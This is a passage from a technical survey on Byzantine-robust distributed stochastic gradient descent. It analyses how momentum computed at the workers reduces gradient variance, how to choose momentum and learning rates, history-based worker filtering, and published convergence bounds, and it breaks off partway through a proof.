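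For 10,000 rounds, the condition on n requires at least 41 Byzantine workers, so with δ = 0.2 the theorem applies only when there are at least 205 workers in total. This limit probably reflects the proof method more than any protection from having fewer workers, since the median with 25 workers has a floor of the same form. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It guarantees only that each algorithm does badly on at least one problem, and the noise in that problem is unusual, with rare, large gradients that all point the same way.

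### What the theorem requires and what it leaves open

To get below the floor without reducing the gradient noise, either the server or the workers must link each worker's gradients across rounds. If workers send raw gradients, the server has to do this, so it must know which messages came from the same worker. With worker momentum, each worker combines its own gradients before sending a message, so the server can use an ordinary memoryless aggregator. In both cases, the set of Byzantine workers must stay fixed, because otherwise the tallies in the two problems would also match.

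The theorem leaves room for remedies other than momentum. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives the floor as order f/(n − 2f) · σ²/μ, which grows as f approaches n/2, and names two ways around it, momentum or larger mini-batches as training converges. Larger mini-batches lower the floor by reducing σ², without linking rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) adds variance reduction, a family of methods that correct each new gradient with information from earlier ones, and credits a 2020 paper by Wu and colleagues with first using it against Byzantine workers. In the oldest approach, the server keeps a record for each worker and excludes those whose records look wrong.

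### Filtering workers by their history

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proposed such a filter a year before the two attacks appeared. It works for convex losses. For each worker i, the server keeps two running totals:

- B_i, the sum of all gradients the worker has sent
- A_i, the sum of the inner products of those gradients with x − x_start, the displacement of the parameters from their starting point

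In every round, the server compares each worker's totals with the median of the A values and with a B vector that is close to those of more than half the workers. It permanently removes any worker whose totals are too far from either, then averages the current gradients of the rest. It also removes any worker whose latest gradient alone is too far from the majority.

The totals A_i and B_i track the damage directly. In a convex problem, the harm from a wrong gradient depends on the inner product of its error with x − x*, where x* is the optimum. We can split x − x* into x − x_start, which changes during training, and x_start − x*, which is fixed. A_i limits the harm from the changing part, and B_i limits the harm from the fixed part. If only B_i were used, an attacker could reverse its errors as the parameters moved, so that they cancelled in the sum but still did harm.

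The allowed deviation for B_i is 4V√(T · C), where V is the largest possible error of an honest gradient and C is a logarithmic factor. Honest noise adds up in proportion to √T, so with high probability no honest worker ever exceeds this limit. A constant shift adds up in proportion to T and eventually does, so attackers can stay in the system indefinitely only by doing less and less harm per round. With 25 workers and a 1% chance of wrongly removing anyone, a worker can deviate from the reference by an average of about 0.18V per round over 10,000 rounds, but only about 0.02V per round over a million.

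This is why the filter has no error floor. If D bounds the distance from the starting point to the optimum, Alistarh and colleagues prove that the excess loss after T rounds is at most of order

LD²/T + DV/√(nT) + δDV/√T

up to logarithmic factors. Every term goes to zero as T grows. They also prove a matching lower bound for the last two terms, so no algorithm can substantially improve on the price of the attack, δDV/√T.

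The filter does not carry over to neural networks, whose training losses are not convex. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) found a simple attack that made the filter remove most of the honest workers, diverge or settle on a very poor model. Their replacement, SafeguardSGD, drops A_i and sums each worker's gradients over a short window of rounds and a longer one. It removes a worker when either sum strays too far from the majority. It needs on the order of (δ² + 1/n)/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a point where the squared gradient length is at most ε. With small random perturbations and more rounds, it can also escape saddle points and find an approximate local minimum.

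In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had Byzantine workers behave honestly for half a pass through the data before starting the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. At first, every worker's distance from the reference grew roughly as √t. Once the attack began, the attackers' distance grew linearly, and the server soon caught them. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack to stay just under the thresholds. It escaped detection but lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

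Both filters need stronger assumptions about noise than the variance bound σ². Their main theorems require every honest gradient to be within V of the true gradient, which, as Karimireddy and colleagues object, rules out even normally distributed noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that their results also hold, up to logarithmic factors, if the probability of a large error falls as fast as it does for a normal distribution. That still excludes heavy-tailed noise. With the skewed density 3/x⁴, for example, about one draw in a million exceeds 100, which is more than 110 standard deviations above the mean. An honest worker that drew such a gradient could look like an attacker and be removed.

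Such mistakes do more harm when removal is permanent. SafeguardSGD can readmit all workers at the end of each long window, which also helps when a machine fails temporarily. But Karimireddy and colleagues consider the results sensitive to the choice of window. The thresholds need tuning too, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues set theirs by first running the task on an honest worker.

Karimireddy and colleagues also found that SafeguardSGD removes a suspect only from the next round onward, so every attacker gets one message through. When four of ten workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸, that single round damaged the model beyond recovery. If V is known, the server can easily prevent this by rejecting any gradient implausibly far from the majority before using it, as the 2018 filter already does. Worker momentum relies on the same difference between √t and t, but it needs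 only a bound on the variance and doesn't require identifying which workers to exclude.

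## How much does momentum at the workers reduce the disagreement?

After enough rounds, worker momentum divides the variance of each honest message by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 for β = 0.9 and 199 for β = 0.99. The honest spread falls by the same factor, and so does the bound on the squared aggregation error for any rule with a finite κ.

### The variance of a running average

Write each honest gradient as the true gradient plus noise, g_t = ∇F(x_(t-1)) + e_t, where e_t has mean zero and variance σ². (The usual assumption only bounds the variance by σ², but the calculation is simpler if we treat it as exact.) Writing out the running average in full gives

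m_t = (1 − β) · (g_t + β · g_(t-1) + β² · g_(t-2) + … + β^(t-1) · g_1)

Its variance follows in four steps.

1. The noise in m_t is (1 − β) · (e_t + β · e_(t-1) + … + β^(t-1) · e_1).
2. The squared length of this sum contains the squared length of each noise term and the inner products between noise terms from different rounds. These inner products average zero, because new noise has mean zero whatever the earlier noise was.
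3. That leaves (1 − β)² · σ² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + … + β^(2(t-1))).
4. The series in brackets adds up to (1 − β^(2t))/(1 − β²). Since 1 − β² = (1 − β)(1 + β), the variance is

σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β) · (1 − β^(2t))

The last factor approaches 1 as t grows, so the variance settles at σ²/19 for β = 0.9 and σ²/199 for β = 0.99. A plain average of k gradients has variance σ²/k, so a running average with β = 0.9 is eventually as precise as an average of 19 gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues describe momentum roughly as averaging over the last 1/(1 − β) gradients, which gives reductions of 10 and 100, about half the true values.

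Momentum makes the noise much smaller within a single round, where a robust aggregator compares messages, but it does not reduce the total noise that enters training. A gradient has weight 1 − β in the current message, (1 − β)β in the next, and so on, and these weights add up to 1. Under plain averaging, the parameters would therefore eventually receive the full noise of every gradient, spread over more rounds.

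### From one worker's noise to the honest spread

When all honest workers draw from the same data, the true gradients in their running averages are identical, because the server sends everyone the same parameters. These gradients cancel when we subtract one honest message from another, so the disagreement comes only from noise. With n − f honest workers, the expected spread is the variance of one message multiplied by 1 − 1/(n − f). For 20 honest workers, the spread falls from 0.95σ² without momentum to 0.05σ² at β = 0.9 and 0.005σ² at β = 0.99.

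Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a bound of this kind by following each honest worker's distance from the honest average. Let d_t = m_t^i − m̄_t be this difference for worker i, and let ḡ_t be the average honest gradient. Then

d_t = β · d_(t-1) + (1 − β) · (g_t^i − ḡ_t)

The last bracket has mean zero given everything that happened earlier, so the expected squared length of d_t is β² times the previous one plus (1 − β)² times that of the bracket. Repeating this over many rounds gives a long-run bound of

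2 · (1 − β)/(1 + β) · (1 + 1/(n − f)) · σ²

With 20 honest workers, this is about 2.2 times the exact value, because the proof uses a loose bound on the size of the bracketed expression.

The proof requires neither a smooth loss nor a robust aggregator. Attackers who mislead the server can move the parameters to bad values, but they cannot push the honest workers' messages further apart as long as the noise bound holds at those values. Allouah and colleagues prove a similar bound for workers with different data, but it includes an extra term for the differences in data, and momentum does not shrink that term.

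The bound on the median's expected squared error is its coefficient κ times the spread. With 25 workers and five attackers, κ ≈ 7.1, so the bound falls from about 6.8σ² without momentum to 0.36σ² at β = 0.9 and 0.034σ² at β = 0.99.

### The median example with momentum

In the earlier example, the true gradient was 1 and honest gradients had a standard deviation of 4. Momentum with β = 0.9 lowers this standard deviation to 4/√19 ≈ 0.92. If the five attackers send very low values, the median still falls 0.315 standard deviations short on average, but that is now a much smaller distance:

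1 − 0.315 × 0.92 ≈ 0.71

The table repeats the calculation for other cases. It assumes that the gradient stays at 1 and that momentum has had time to settle.

| | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of an honest message | 4 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Median, attackers send very low values | −0.26 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Median, *A Little Is Enough* with z = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
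| Trimmed mean, attackers send very low values | −0.62 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Without momentum, the median's output is negative in 59% of rounds. At β = 0.9, this happens in about one round in 300, and at β = 0.99 practically never. Over 100 rounds, the shifts from very low messages add up to 126 without momentum, about 29 at β = 0.9, and about 9 at β = 0.99. The honest gradients add up to 100 over the same period, so with momentum the attack slows training instead of reversing it.

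Momentum also lets the median withstand more noise. Without momentum, the median's average output changes sign when the standard deviation of the gradient noise reaches about 3.2 times the gradient. This threshold rises to about 14 times the gradient at β = 0.9 and 45 times at β = 0.99. The increase matters most late in training, when the gradient is small relative to the noise.

Karimireddy and colleagues attribute the benefit to averaging, which shrinks the honest workers' noise but not a constant Byzantine shift, making the shift easier to detect. For example, under inner-product manipulation with γ = 0.1, the attackers' message of about −0.1 is 0.275 standard deviations below the true gradient without momentum, 1.2 at β = 0.9 and 3.9 at β = 0.99. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* stays just as well hidden because its shift is a multiple of the honest standard deviation, but the shift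 shrinks with the noise, so the attack does less harm.

On the parabola μx²/2, the same attack kept the parameters away from the minimum and left an excess loss of about 0.015σ²/μ. Momentum divides this excess loss by 19 or 199 if the learning rate is small enough for the parameters to settle. A fixed β therefore lowers the error floor but does not remove it.

Even at β = 0.99, the example fails the older conditions for resilience. Its variance-norm ratio falls from 16 to 0.84 at β = 0.9 and 0.08 at β = 0.99, but the proof for the median requires a ratio below 0.05. That would take β above about 0.994, and Krum's limit would take β above about 0.999. The limits based on the newer coefficients are easier to meet. At β = 0.99, the expected spread is 0.076 times the squared gradient norm, below the limits of about 1/7 for the median and 1/8 for Krum.

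Averaging also reduces the errors that median-like rules make when there is no attacker. In the earlier example where each gradient is −1 or +1, the median of many workers' momentums is close to the true mean of 0, because those momentums take many values between −1 and +1. For the skewed density 3/x⁴, the median of raw gradients is 0.24 below the mean. The median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean, so with momentum at β = 0.99 the gap is at most 0.06.

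### Why the variance rises in the raw-sum form

In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), the conference version of their 2020 preprint, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault say that their method lowers the variance-norm ratio "despite increasing the variance". They use the raw sum u_t, which is 1/(1 − β) times as long as the running average, so their statement is consistent with the derivation above.

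The long-run variance of the raw sum is σ²/(1 − β²). If the gradient stays constant, the mean of the raw sum grows to 1/(1 − β) times the gradient. The table shows how both affect the ratio.

| | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the raw sum | 5.3σ² | 50σ² |
| Squared length of its mean, relative to one gradient | 100 | 10,000 |
| Variance-norm ratio, relative to one gradient | 1/19 | 1/199 |

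When workers send raw sums, the variance rises, but the squared mean rises far more, so the ratio of variance to squared mean falls by the same factor as for the running average. Rescaling every message multiplies both by the same number, so the ratio is the same whether workers send sums or averages. The spread changes with the scale, so a spread measured for raw sums is not comparable with one measured for single gradients.

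### The first rounds

The reduction takes time to build up. In the first round, a running average that starts from zero equals (1 − β) · g_1. At β = 0.99, its variance is σ²/10,000, but its mean is also a hundredth of the gradient, so the variance-norm ratio has not improved.

For a constant gradient, the mean of m_t is 1 − β^t times the gradient. Dividing the variance by the square of this factor shows that, in round t, momentum multiplies the ratio by

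(1 − β)/(1 + β) · (1 + β^t)/(1 − β^t)

The table gives the resulting reductions. Its last column is for momentum that starts equal to the first gradient, as in the version of momentum that Karimireddy and colleagues analyse.

| Round | β = 0.9, from zero | β = 0.99, from zero | β = 0.99, from the first gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | none | none |
| 10 | 9-fold | 10-fold | 1.2-fold |
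| 100 | 19-fold | 92-fold | 7-fold |
| 500 | 19-fold | 196-fold | 197-fold |

No weighted average of t equally noisy gradients can reduce the ratio more than t-fold. Momentum that starts from zero with β = 0.99 comes close to this limit for the first 100 rounds, because it weights the gradients so far almost equally. A high β therefore has no disadvantage in variance early on, though its full benefit takes hundreds of rounds to appear.

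Starting momentum from the first gradient avoids the very short early messages but gives that gradient too much influence. At β = 0.99, it still has 37% of the weight in round 100. In the median example with very low Byzantine messages, the average output becomes positive in round 25 with this start, compared with round 2 when momentum starts from zero. Starting from zero also makes the wrong step in round 1 a hundredth as long. To send full-length messages from the beginning, a worker can start from zero and divide m_t by 1 − β^t, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

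### Why momentum at the server does not have this effect

Server and worker momentum give the same result only if the aggregator is linear, like the plain average, and none of the five robust rules is linear.

With server momentum, the aggregator still receives messages with the full variance σ², so attackers can shift its output as far as before. If its average output is ∇F + b, where b is a constant error, the server's running average also settles at ∇F + b, because its weights add up to 1. This averaging reduces the random error but not b.

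In the median example, server momentum leaves the aggregator's average output at −0.26. Without momentum, the output has the wrong sign in 59% of rounds. Server momentum reduces the random variation around the average, so the step has the wrong sign in about 84% of rounds at β = 0.9 and in more than 99.9% at β = 0.99. Under the same attack, worker momentum gives average outputs of 0.71 at β = 0.9 and 0.91 at β = 0.99.

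Moving the average to the workers adds little overhead. Each worker must store one extra vector the length of the model's parameter list, but its message to the server stays the same size. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the change as having no additional overhead compared with server momentum.

### When the gradient changes direction

The reduction in the variance-norm ratio was derived for a constant gradient. During training, the gradient changes as the parameters move, and past gradients can partly cancel the current one. This shrinks the norm of the mean momentum, so the ratio can rise even though the noise has fallen.

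El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call straightness. If ∇_t is the true gradient in round t, its straightness is

S_t = 2 · (β · ⟨∇_t, ∇_(t-1)⟩ + β² · ⟨∇_t, ∇_(t-2)⟩ + … )

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product. S_t is positive when the current gradient points broadly the same way as recent ones and negative when it points against them. For a constant gradient, it approaches 2β/(1 − β) times the squared gradient length, or 18 times at β = 0.9. (The preprint gives the limit as 1/(1 − β), which is too low.)

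Let r_t be the variance-norm ratio of a raw gradient in round t, R_t the ratio of the raw sum u_t, and U_t the length of that sum's mean. Worker momentum gives a ratio no higher than that of a raw gradient exactly when

S_t ≥ β² · U_(t-1)² · (R_(t-1)/r_t − 1)

If momentum's ratio in the previous round was lower than a raw gradient's is now, the right-hand side is negative, so the condition can hold despite some curvature. When the noise level is constant and momentum has settled, the condition is that the mean of the running average must be at least √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times as long as the current gradient. This minimum is 23% of the gradient's length at β = 0.9 and 7% at β = 0.99.

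A gradient that keeps its length but turns by the same angle θ in every round shows how much curvature is too much. Momentum then multiplies the ratio by

(1 − 2β · cos θ + β²)/(1 − β²)

This is below 1 only if cos θ is greater than β, so the gradient must turn by less than about 26° per round at β = 0.9 and 8° at β = 0.99. If it turns by 10° per round, β = 0.9 still lowers the ratio about fivefold, but β = 0.99 raises it by about half. The worst case is a gradient that reverses in every round, which might happen if long steps make the parameters jump back and forth across a valley. At β = 0.9, momentum then raises the ratio 19-fold, the same factor by which it lowers the ratio when the gradient is constant.

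A smaller learning rate makes the path straighter, because shorter steps on a smooth loss keep recent gradients more alike. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the reversed or shrunken gradients used in inner-product manipulation can also shorten the server's steps, which can make momentum more effective in the following rounds.

In their experiments, straightness was always positive and rising for roughly the first dozen steps, then moved between positive and negative values. They call worker momentum a "double-edged sword" for this reason, and suggest either switching to server momentum whenever the condition fails or lowering β as the path becomes more curved. Both would need an estimate of the curvature, because the condition depends on true gradients that neither the server nor the workers have access to. Switching to server momentum would also expose the aggregator to the full gradient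 noise again.

The ratio can rise without the honest workers disagreeing more. On a curved path, Farhadkhani and colleagues' bound still guarantees that their messages are close together, but the average message may be short or out of date. The ratio also ignores direction. If a gradient of 1 suddenly becomes −1, the mean momentum at β = 0.9 stays positive for six more rounds, and in the first four of those its ratio is still lower than a raw gradient's. Later analyses therefore separately bound the honest spread and the lag, which is the gap between the average momentum and the current gradient.

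### What the derivation assumes

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* gives a condition that is sufficient for the calculation and weaker than full independence of the noise across rounds. Given everything that happened before a round, each honest gradient must be correct on average and have variance at most σ², and the noise at different honest workers must be independent. The amount of noise may still depend on the parameters, and therefore on earlier noise and on the attackers.

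Momentum removes less of a worker's noise when that noise is correlated over time. If the correlation is ½ between neighbouring rounds, ¼ between rounds two apart, and so on, then at β = 0.9 the variance falls only about 7-fold, compared with 19-fold for uncorrelated noise. Momentum does not shrink an error that is the same in every round, so it cannot remove disagreement caused by differences in the workers' data.

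Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that, given the past, honest workers' momentums need not follow the same distribution even when their raw gradients do. A worker whose recent noise was high will probably send a high message again, because the noise in successive messages has correlation β. The older proofs for Krum and the median assume that honest messages are independent draws from one distribution, so those proofs do not apply directly. Guarantees based on λ or κ still apply because they hold for any set of vectors.

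Finally, the same workers must stay honest throughout, because the proof follows each worker's running average from the first round. If a worker computes corrupted gradients and then recovers, its running average still contains them. After ten correct rounds, the old average keeps 35% of its weight at β = 0.9 and 90% at β = 0.99.

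## What does momentum cost in speed, and how should it be set?

Worker momentum brings the honest workers' messages closer together, but it also makes them partly out of date, because most of the gradients in each running average come from earlier parameters. Raising β makes the messages less noisy but more out of date, so an intermediate value works best. That value depends largely on how far the parameters move in each round.

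### How large the lag can get

Suppose no step of the server is longer than s. A gradient that is k rounds old then comes from parameters at most k · s away, so by smoothness it differs from the current gradient by at most L · k · s. Its weight in the running average is (1 − β) · β^k. Adding up these contributions bounds the lag once the first rounds are long past:

lag ≤ L · s · (1 − β) · (β + 2β² + 3β³ + …) = L · s · β/(1 − β)

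The factor β/(1 − β) is the average age of the gradients in the running average. This age is 9 rounds at β = 0.9 and 99 rounds at β = 0.99. The lag reaches the bound if the parameters move in a straight line by s per round and the gradient changes at the maximum rate L. The lag is smaller if successive steps partly cancel.

Attackers can also increase the lag. The step length s depends on the aggregator's output, including any error the attackers cause, so they can lengthen the steps and make the honest workers' old gradients less relevant.

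### The trade-off between noise and lag

The convergence proof by Farhadkhani and colleagues tracks two distances. The drift is the distance from one honest worker's momentum to the honest average, and the deviation is the distance from that average to the true gradient. If Lη is small, the expected change in the loss in one round satisfies, approximately,

2 · (change in loss) ≤ −η · ‖∇F‖² + 2η · (deviation)² + 2η · (aggregation error)²

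Drift affects the bound through the aggregation error. The bound guarantees progress when the squared gradient length is more than twice the sum of the two squared errors.

A higher β reduces the drift but lets the deviation build up. As a vector, the deviation follows the rule

new deviation = β · (old deviation) + (1 − β) · (average new noise) − β · (change in the true gradient)

When β is close to 1, each step adds little noise to the deviation, but it keeps almost all of the old deviation and adds almost all of the latest change in the gradient. If the deviation is large, the loss can rise for a while. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore measure progress by twice the loss plus a multiple of the squared deviation, and choose β so that this sum falls.

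A simple example shows how to balance noise error against lag error. Let α = 1 − β be the weight on the newest gradient. Suppose the noise error is 4√α, which matches the earlier example's standard deviation of 4 at α = 1, and the lag error is 0.002/α, which corresponds to L · s = 0.002.

| α | β | Noise error | Lag error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.002 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.02 | 1.28 |
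| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 2.13 |

The total is lowest at α = 0.01, where the noise error is twice the lag error. If the true gradient has length 1, as in the median example, any total below 1 guarantees a step in a direction that lowers the loss, provided the step is short enough. Every β between about 0.942 and 0.9975 achieves this, so the choice is fairly forgiving. (Both formulas slightly overstate the errors. With the exact long-run variance and the exact lag bound, the best α is about 0.013 and the total about 0.48.)

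Shorter steps reduce the total error. If L · s falls by a factor of eight, the best α falls by a factor of four, to 0.0025, and the total error halves to 0.3. But the parameters then take eight times as many rounds to travel the same distance.

### What the proofs prescribe

The published analyses all make α proportional to Lη. Karimireddy and colleagues set α = 8Lη. Farhadkhani and colleagues set β = √(1 − 24Lη), which makes α about 12Lη when the learning rate is small. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses β = 1 − 12Lη in its analysis of non-convex losses.

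The lag bound explains why α is set proportional to η. If the aggregator's recent outputs have length at most M, the steps have length at most ηM, and the lag is at most LηM/α. With α = 8Lη, this bound is M/8, so the lag stays a small fraction of the message however short the gradient becomes. A smaller α would increase that fraction, and a larger one would admit more noise than necessary.

In the table's example, with L = 1, a gradient of length 1 and η = 0.002, the 2021 rule gives α = 0.016 and a total error of 0.63. The 2022 rule gives α ≈ 0.024 and a total error of 0.71. Both errors are close to the minimum of 0.6.

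Too high a β also makes training overshoot. On a parabola with curvature L, without noise or attackers, the parameters approach the minimum smoothly only if

Lη ≤ (1 − √β)/(1 + √β)

which is close to α/4. Above this limit, old gradients keep pushing the parameters forward after they have passed the minimum. The limit on Lη is 1 without momentum, 0.026 at β = 0.9 and 0.0025 at β = 0.99. The rule α = 8Lη keeps the learning rate at about half the limit.

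A server that follows the rule must make its learning rate ten times smaller when it raises β from 0.9 to 0.99, and this is the main way momentum slows training. In a long, noisy run the slowdown may be small, because ordinary SGD needs short steps anyway. Karimireddy and colleagues show that, without attackers, SGD with their choice of momentum converges at the best possible rate for SGD on smooth non-convex losses, up to a constant factor.

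The convention also affects this rule. If workers send raw sums, the equivalent running-average learning rate is η/α, so the rule becomes α² = 8Lη. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 then requires a learning rate 100 times smaller.

### Why more attackers call for smaller steps

Karimireddy and colleagues choose the learning rate first and derive α from it. For a run of T rounds, they use

η = √( (F(x_0) − min F + 5cδσ²/(16L)) / (20LTσ² · (2/n + cδ)) )

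or 1/(8L) if that is smaller. Here c is the quality constant from their definition of a robust aggregator. More attackers increase cδ, so the aggregation error grows for the same honest noise. The messages must then be less noisy, which requires a smaller α, and the learning rate has to fall with it to keep the lag in check.

The table shows the formula's results for the trimmed mean with 25 workers, σ = 4, L = 1, 10,000 rounds and a starting loss 10 above the minimum.

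| Attackers | cδ | η | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0063 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.0039 | 0.969 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.0019 | 0.985 |

Five attackers cut the learning rate to less than a third of its value without attackers. (A remark after the theorem prints the dependence on δ upside down, but the advice that goes with it, a smaller learning rate and larger momentum, is correct.)

Under this formula, adding workers does not always allow a larger learning rate. The learning rate can grow with √n when there are no attackers, but if the Byzantine fraction is fixed, the term cδ stays the same however many workers join. With five attackers among 25 workers, cδ is already much larger than 2/n. Training four times as long calls for halving both the learning rate and α. Smaller mini-batches increase σ, so they also call for a smaller learning rate and a higher β.

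### Choosing values without knowing L or σ

In practice nobody knows L, which bounds the curvature over all possible parameters. Workers can estimate σ by drawing several mini-batches at the same parameters, but the server would have to allow for false reports.

Even with both constants, the prescribed values would probably be too cautious. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with η = 0.75 and β = 0.99, and most of the robust rules they tested withstood the attacks. Their formula pairs these two values only if L is about 0.001, which would make the loss far flatter than that of a typical neural network. The formulas are more useful for deciding which way to adjust the settings than for choosing exact values.

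A practical alternative is to search for good settings under a simulated attack. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, searched over seven learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and six values of β from 0.8 to 0.999. Their simulated attackers sent the negative of the honest average, which is inner-product manipulation with γ = 1. For each method, they kept the combination with the highest test accuracy after a fixed number of rounds. The combinations kept for ordinary worker momentum had β = 0.9 on all three of their datasets, with learning rates between 0.005 and 0.05. They advise tuning for the aggregator in use and the most severe attack expected.

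A single simulated attack is a weak basis for choosing the momentum setting. A setting that withstands reversed gradients may still be vulnerable to *A Little Is Enough*, which hides its shifts in the noise that momentum is supposed to reduce. It seems safer to test several attacks, including that one, and choose the setting whose worst result is best.

The proportionality between α and η also suggests a smaller search that doesn't require knowing either constant. The search starts from a pair that trains well without attackers, such as η = 0.1 and β = 0.9 in the running-average form. It then reduces η and α by the same factor, to η = 0.05 and β = 0.95, then 0.025 and 0.975, then 0.01 and 0.99, until the simulated attacks do little harm. This keeps the lag at about the same fraction of the message and tests only one line through the grid.

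### Side effects

When momentum starts from zero, workers' early messages are small, which slows the first rounds of training. With a constant gradient, the messages reach half their full size after 7 rounds at β = 0.9, 69 at β = 0.99 and 693 at β = 0.999. Over a long run, the slow start loses the equivalent of β/(1 − β) full steps. This can matter in short runs. Farhadkhani and colleagues included β = 0.999 in their tests and trained on MNIST for 800 rounds. With a constant gradient, 800 rounds at β = 0.999 would cover only about the same distance as 250 full steps.

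A change in the learning rate affects the next step immediately, but the lag adjusts slowly. After a tenfold cut, the running average still contains gradients from when the parameters were moving ten times as fast. The recursion for the deviation implies that the lag bound takes about 21 rounds to fall to twice its new long-run value at β = 0.9, and about 219 at β = 0.99. Meanwhile, the shorter steps limit the harm from the old gradients. Keeping α proportional to the learning rate would also mean raising β after the cut, in this case from 0.9 to 0.99. If β stays at 0.9, the lag becomes smaller than necessary and the noise stays the same.

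For a model with 72 billion parameters, the extra vector that each worker must store takes up 288 gigabytes across the worker's machines, at four bytes per number. Xu and colleagues object to this requirement for small devices that take part only occasionally, and keep the momentum at the server instead.

Centered clipping needs a radius τ that matches the typical distance between honest messages. Karimireddy and colleagues multiply τ by 1 − β, which makes it 10 times smaller at β = 0.9 and 100 times smaller at β = 0.99. The distances due to noise shrink less, by factors of about 4.4 and 14. Their proof sets τ in proportion to those distances, so as β rises, the practical rule clips more tightly than the one in the proof. Tighter clipping limits attackers more, but it also slows the server's response to a changing gradient, because the output can move by at most τ per pass.

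If the radius τ is left unchanged, each attacker can still shift the output by τ/n per pass, however closely the honest workers agree. Farhadkhani and colleagues used a fixed radius of 2 or 5, depending on the dataset. At β = 0.99, centered clipping resisted the *A Little Is Enough* attack but did badly when attackers trained on mislabelled data. The fixed radius may have contributed to this difference.

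### Averaging is different from acceleration

Momentum is better known as a way to speed up optimisation. On a strongly convex loss with exact gradients, gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, but accelerated methods need only about √(L/μ). Nesterov's accelerated method, for example, computes each gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current parameters in the direction of the last step. Worker momentum uses past gradients to cancel noise rather than to take longer steps, as accelerated methods do.

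The two purposes call for very different settings. For strongly convex losses, Shi and colleagues use Nesterov's method with η = 1/L and

β = (√(L/μ) − 1)/(√(L/μ) + 1)

With L/μ = 100, β is about 0.82. Each new gradient is added at full weight, so under a constant gradient the steps grow to 5.5 times their initial length. This is equivalent to using a running average with a learning rate of 5.5/L. At the same β, the averaging rule α = 8Lη would allow a learning rate of only 0.023/L, about 240 times smaller.

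This β also depends only on the shape of the loss. A running average with the same β would divide the noise variance by exactly √(L/μ), here 10, and the server could not raise β to suppress more noise without disrupting the acceleration. Shi and colleagues note that averaging needs β very close to 1, which their accelerated settings do not provide. They instead reduce the noise with larger mini-batches, doubling the batch size at each stage of training.

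*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* has since reported an error in the robust-aggregation part of their original analysis, which holds only if L/μ is bounded. The 2026 paper says a corrected proof exists but was not yet public. Its own accelerated method works for strongly convex losses and exact gradients, and treats the aggregator's output as a gradient with a limited error, part of which may be proportional to the gradient itself. Gradient descent tolerates a squared relative error of up to about 1, but the accelerated method tolerates only about √(μ/L). With L/μ = 100, acceleration cuts both the number of rounds and the tolerable squared relative error about tenfold, ignoring constants and logarithms. This error comes from differences between the workers' data, and in the worst case the tolerable share of Byzantine workers falls by the same factor.

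The paper's logistic regression experiments on MNIST show the same trade-off. Gradient descent was much slower than the accelerated methods but withstood more attackers and larger differences between the workers' data. With exact gradients and identical data, honest workers would all send the same message, so averaging over time would have no noise to remove. Accordingly, when σ = 0, the rule of Karimireddy and colleagues gives η = 1/(8L) and α = 1, which means no momentum.

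Xu and colleagues apply Nesterov's method at the server after robust aggregation, so the aggregator still receives the full gradient noise. Compared with plain SGD at the same learning rate, β = 0.9 makes the part of their error bound that depends on the starting point 10 times smaller and the error floor 172 times larger. Much of this change comes from longer steps. If plain SGD used a learning rate ten times larger, the parts that depend on the starting point would be equal, but the floor with momentum would still be about 17 times higher than plain SGD's.

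Their method was nevertheless fast in experiments. On MNIST, it reached 80% of peak accuracy with a quarter to a third of the communication that plain SGD needed. But under the selected settings, its steps were up to 20 times as long as SGD's, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of acceleration.

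## What convergence rates have been proved?

When all honest workers draw from the same data, worker momentum with a robust aggregator reaches a stationary point at the same rate in T as ordinary SGD, with the average squared gradient length falling in proportion to 1/√T. The error has no floor because the theorems set β based on the length of the run, so that β approaches 1 as T grows. Attackers change only the constant in front of 1/√T, but this constant differs so much between theorems that the number of rounds they require can vary by a factor of thousands.

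### The 2021 theorem

Karimireddy and colleagues proved the first result of this kind. It covers every rule that meets their definition of a robust aggregator, with breakdown point δ_max and quality constant c, as long as δ is at most δ_max. The loss must be smooth, and the gradient noise must have variance at most σ². With their learning rate and α = 8Lη, the average of E‖∇F‖² over T rounds is at most of order

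√( σ²/T · (1/n + cδ) )

The proof tracks the aggregation error ‖m_t − m̄_t‖ between the server's output m_t and the honest workers' average m̄_t, and the deviation e_t = m̄_t − ∇F(x_(t-1)) of that average from the gradient. The initial excess loss is Φ = F(x_0) − min F.

1. Smoothness limits how far the loss can be from its straight-line prediction after a step of −η · m_t. If η is at most 1/L, this gives

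   E F(x_t) ≤ E F(x_(t-1)) − (η/2) · E‖∇F(x_(t-1))‖² + η · E‖e_t‖² + η · E‖m_t − m̄_t‖²

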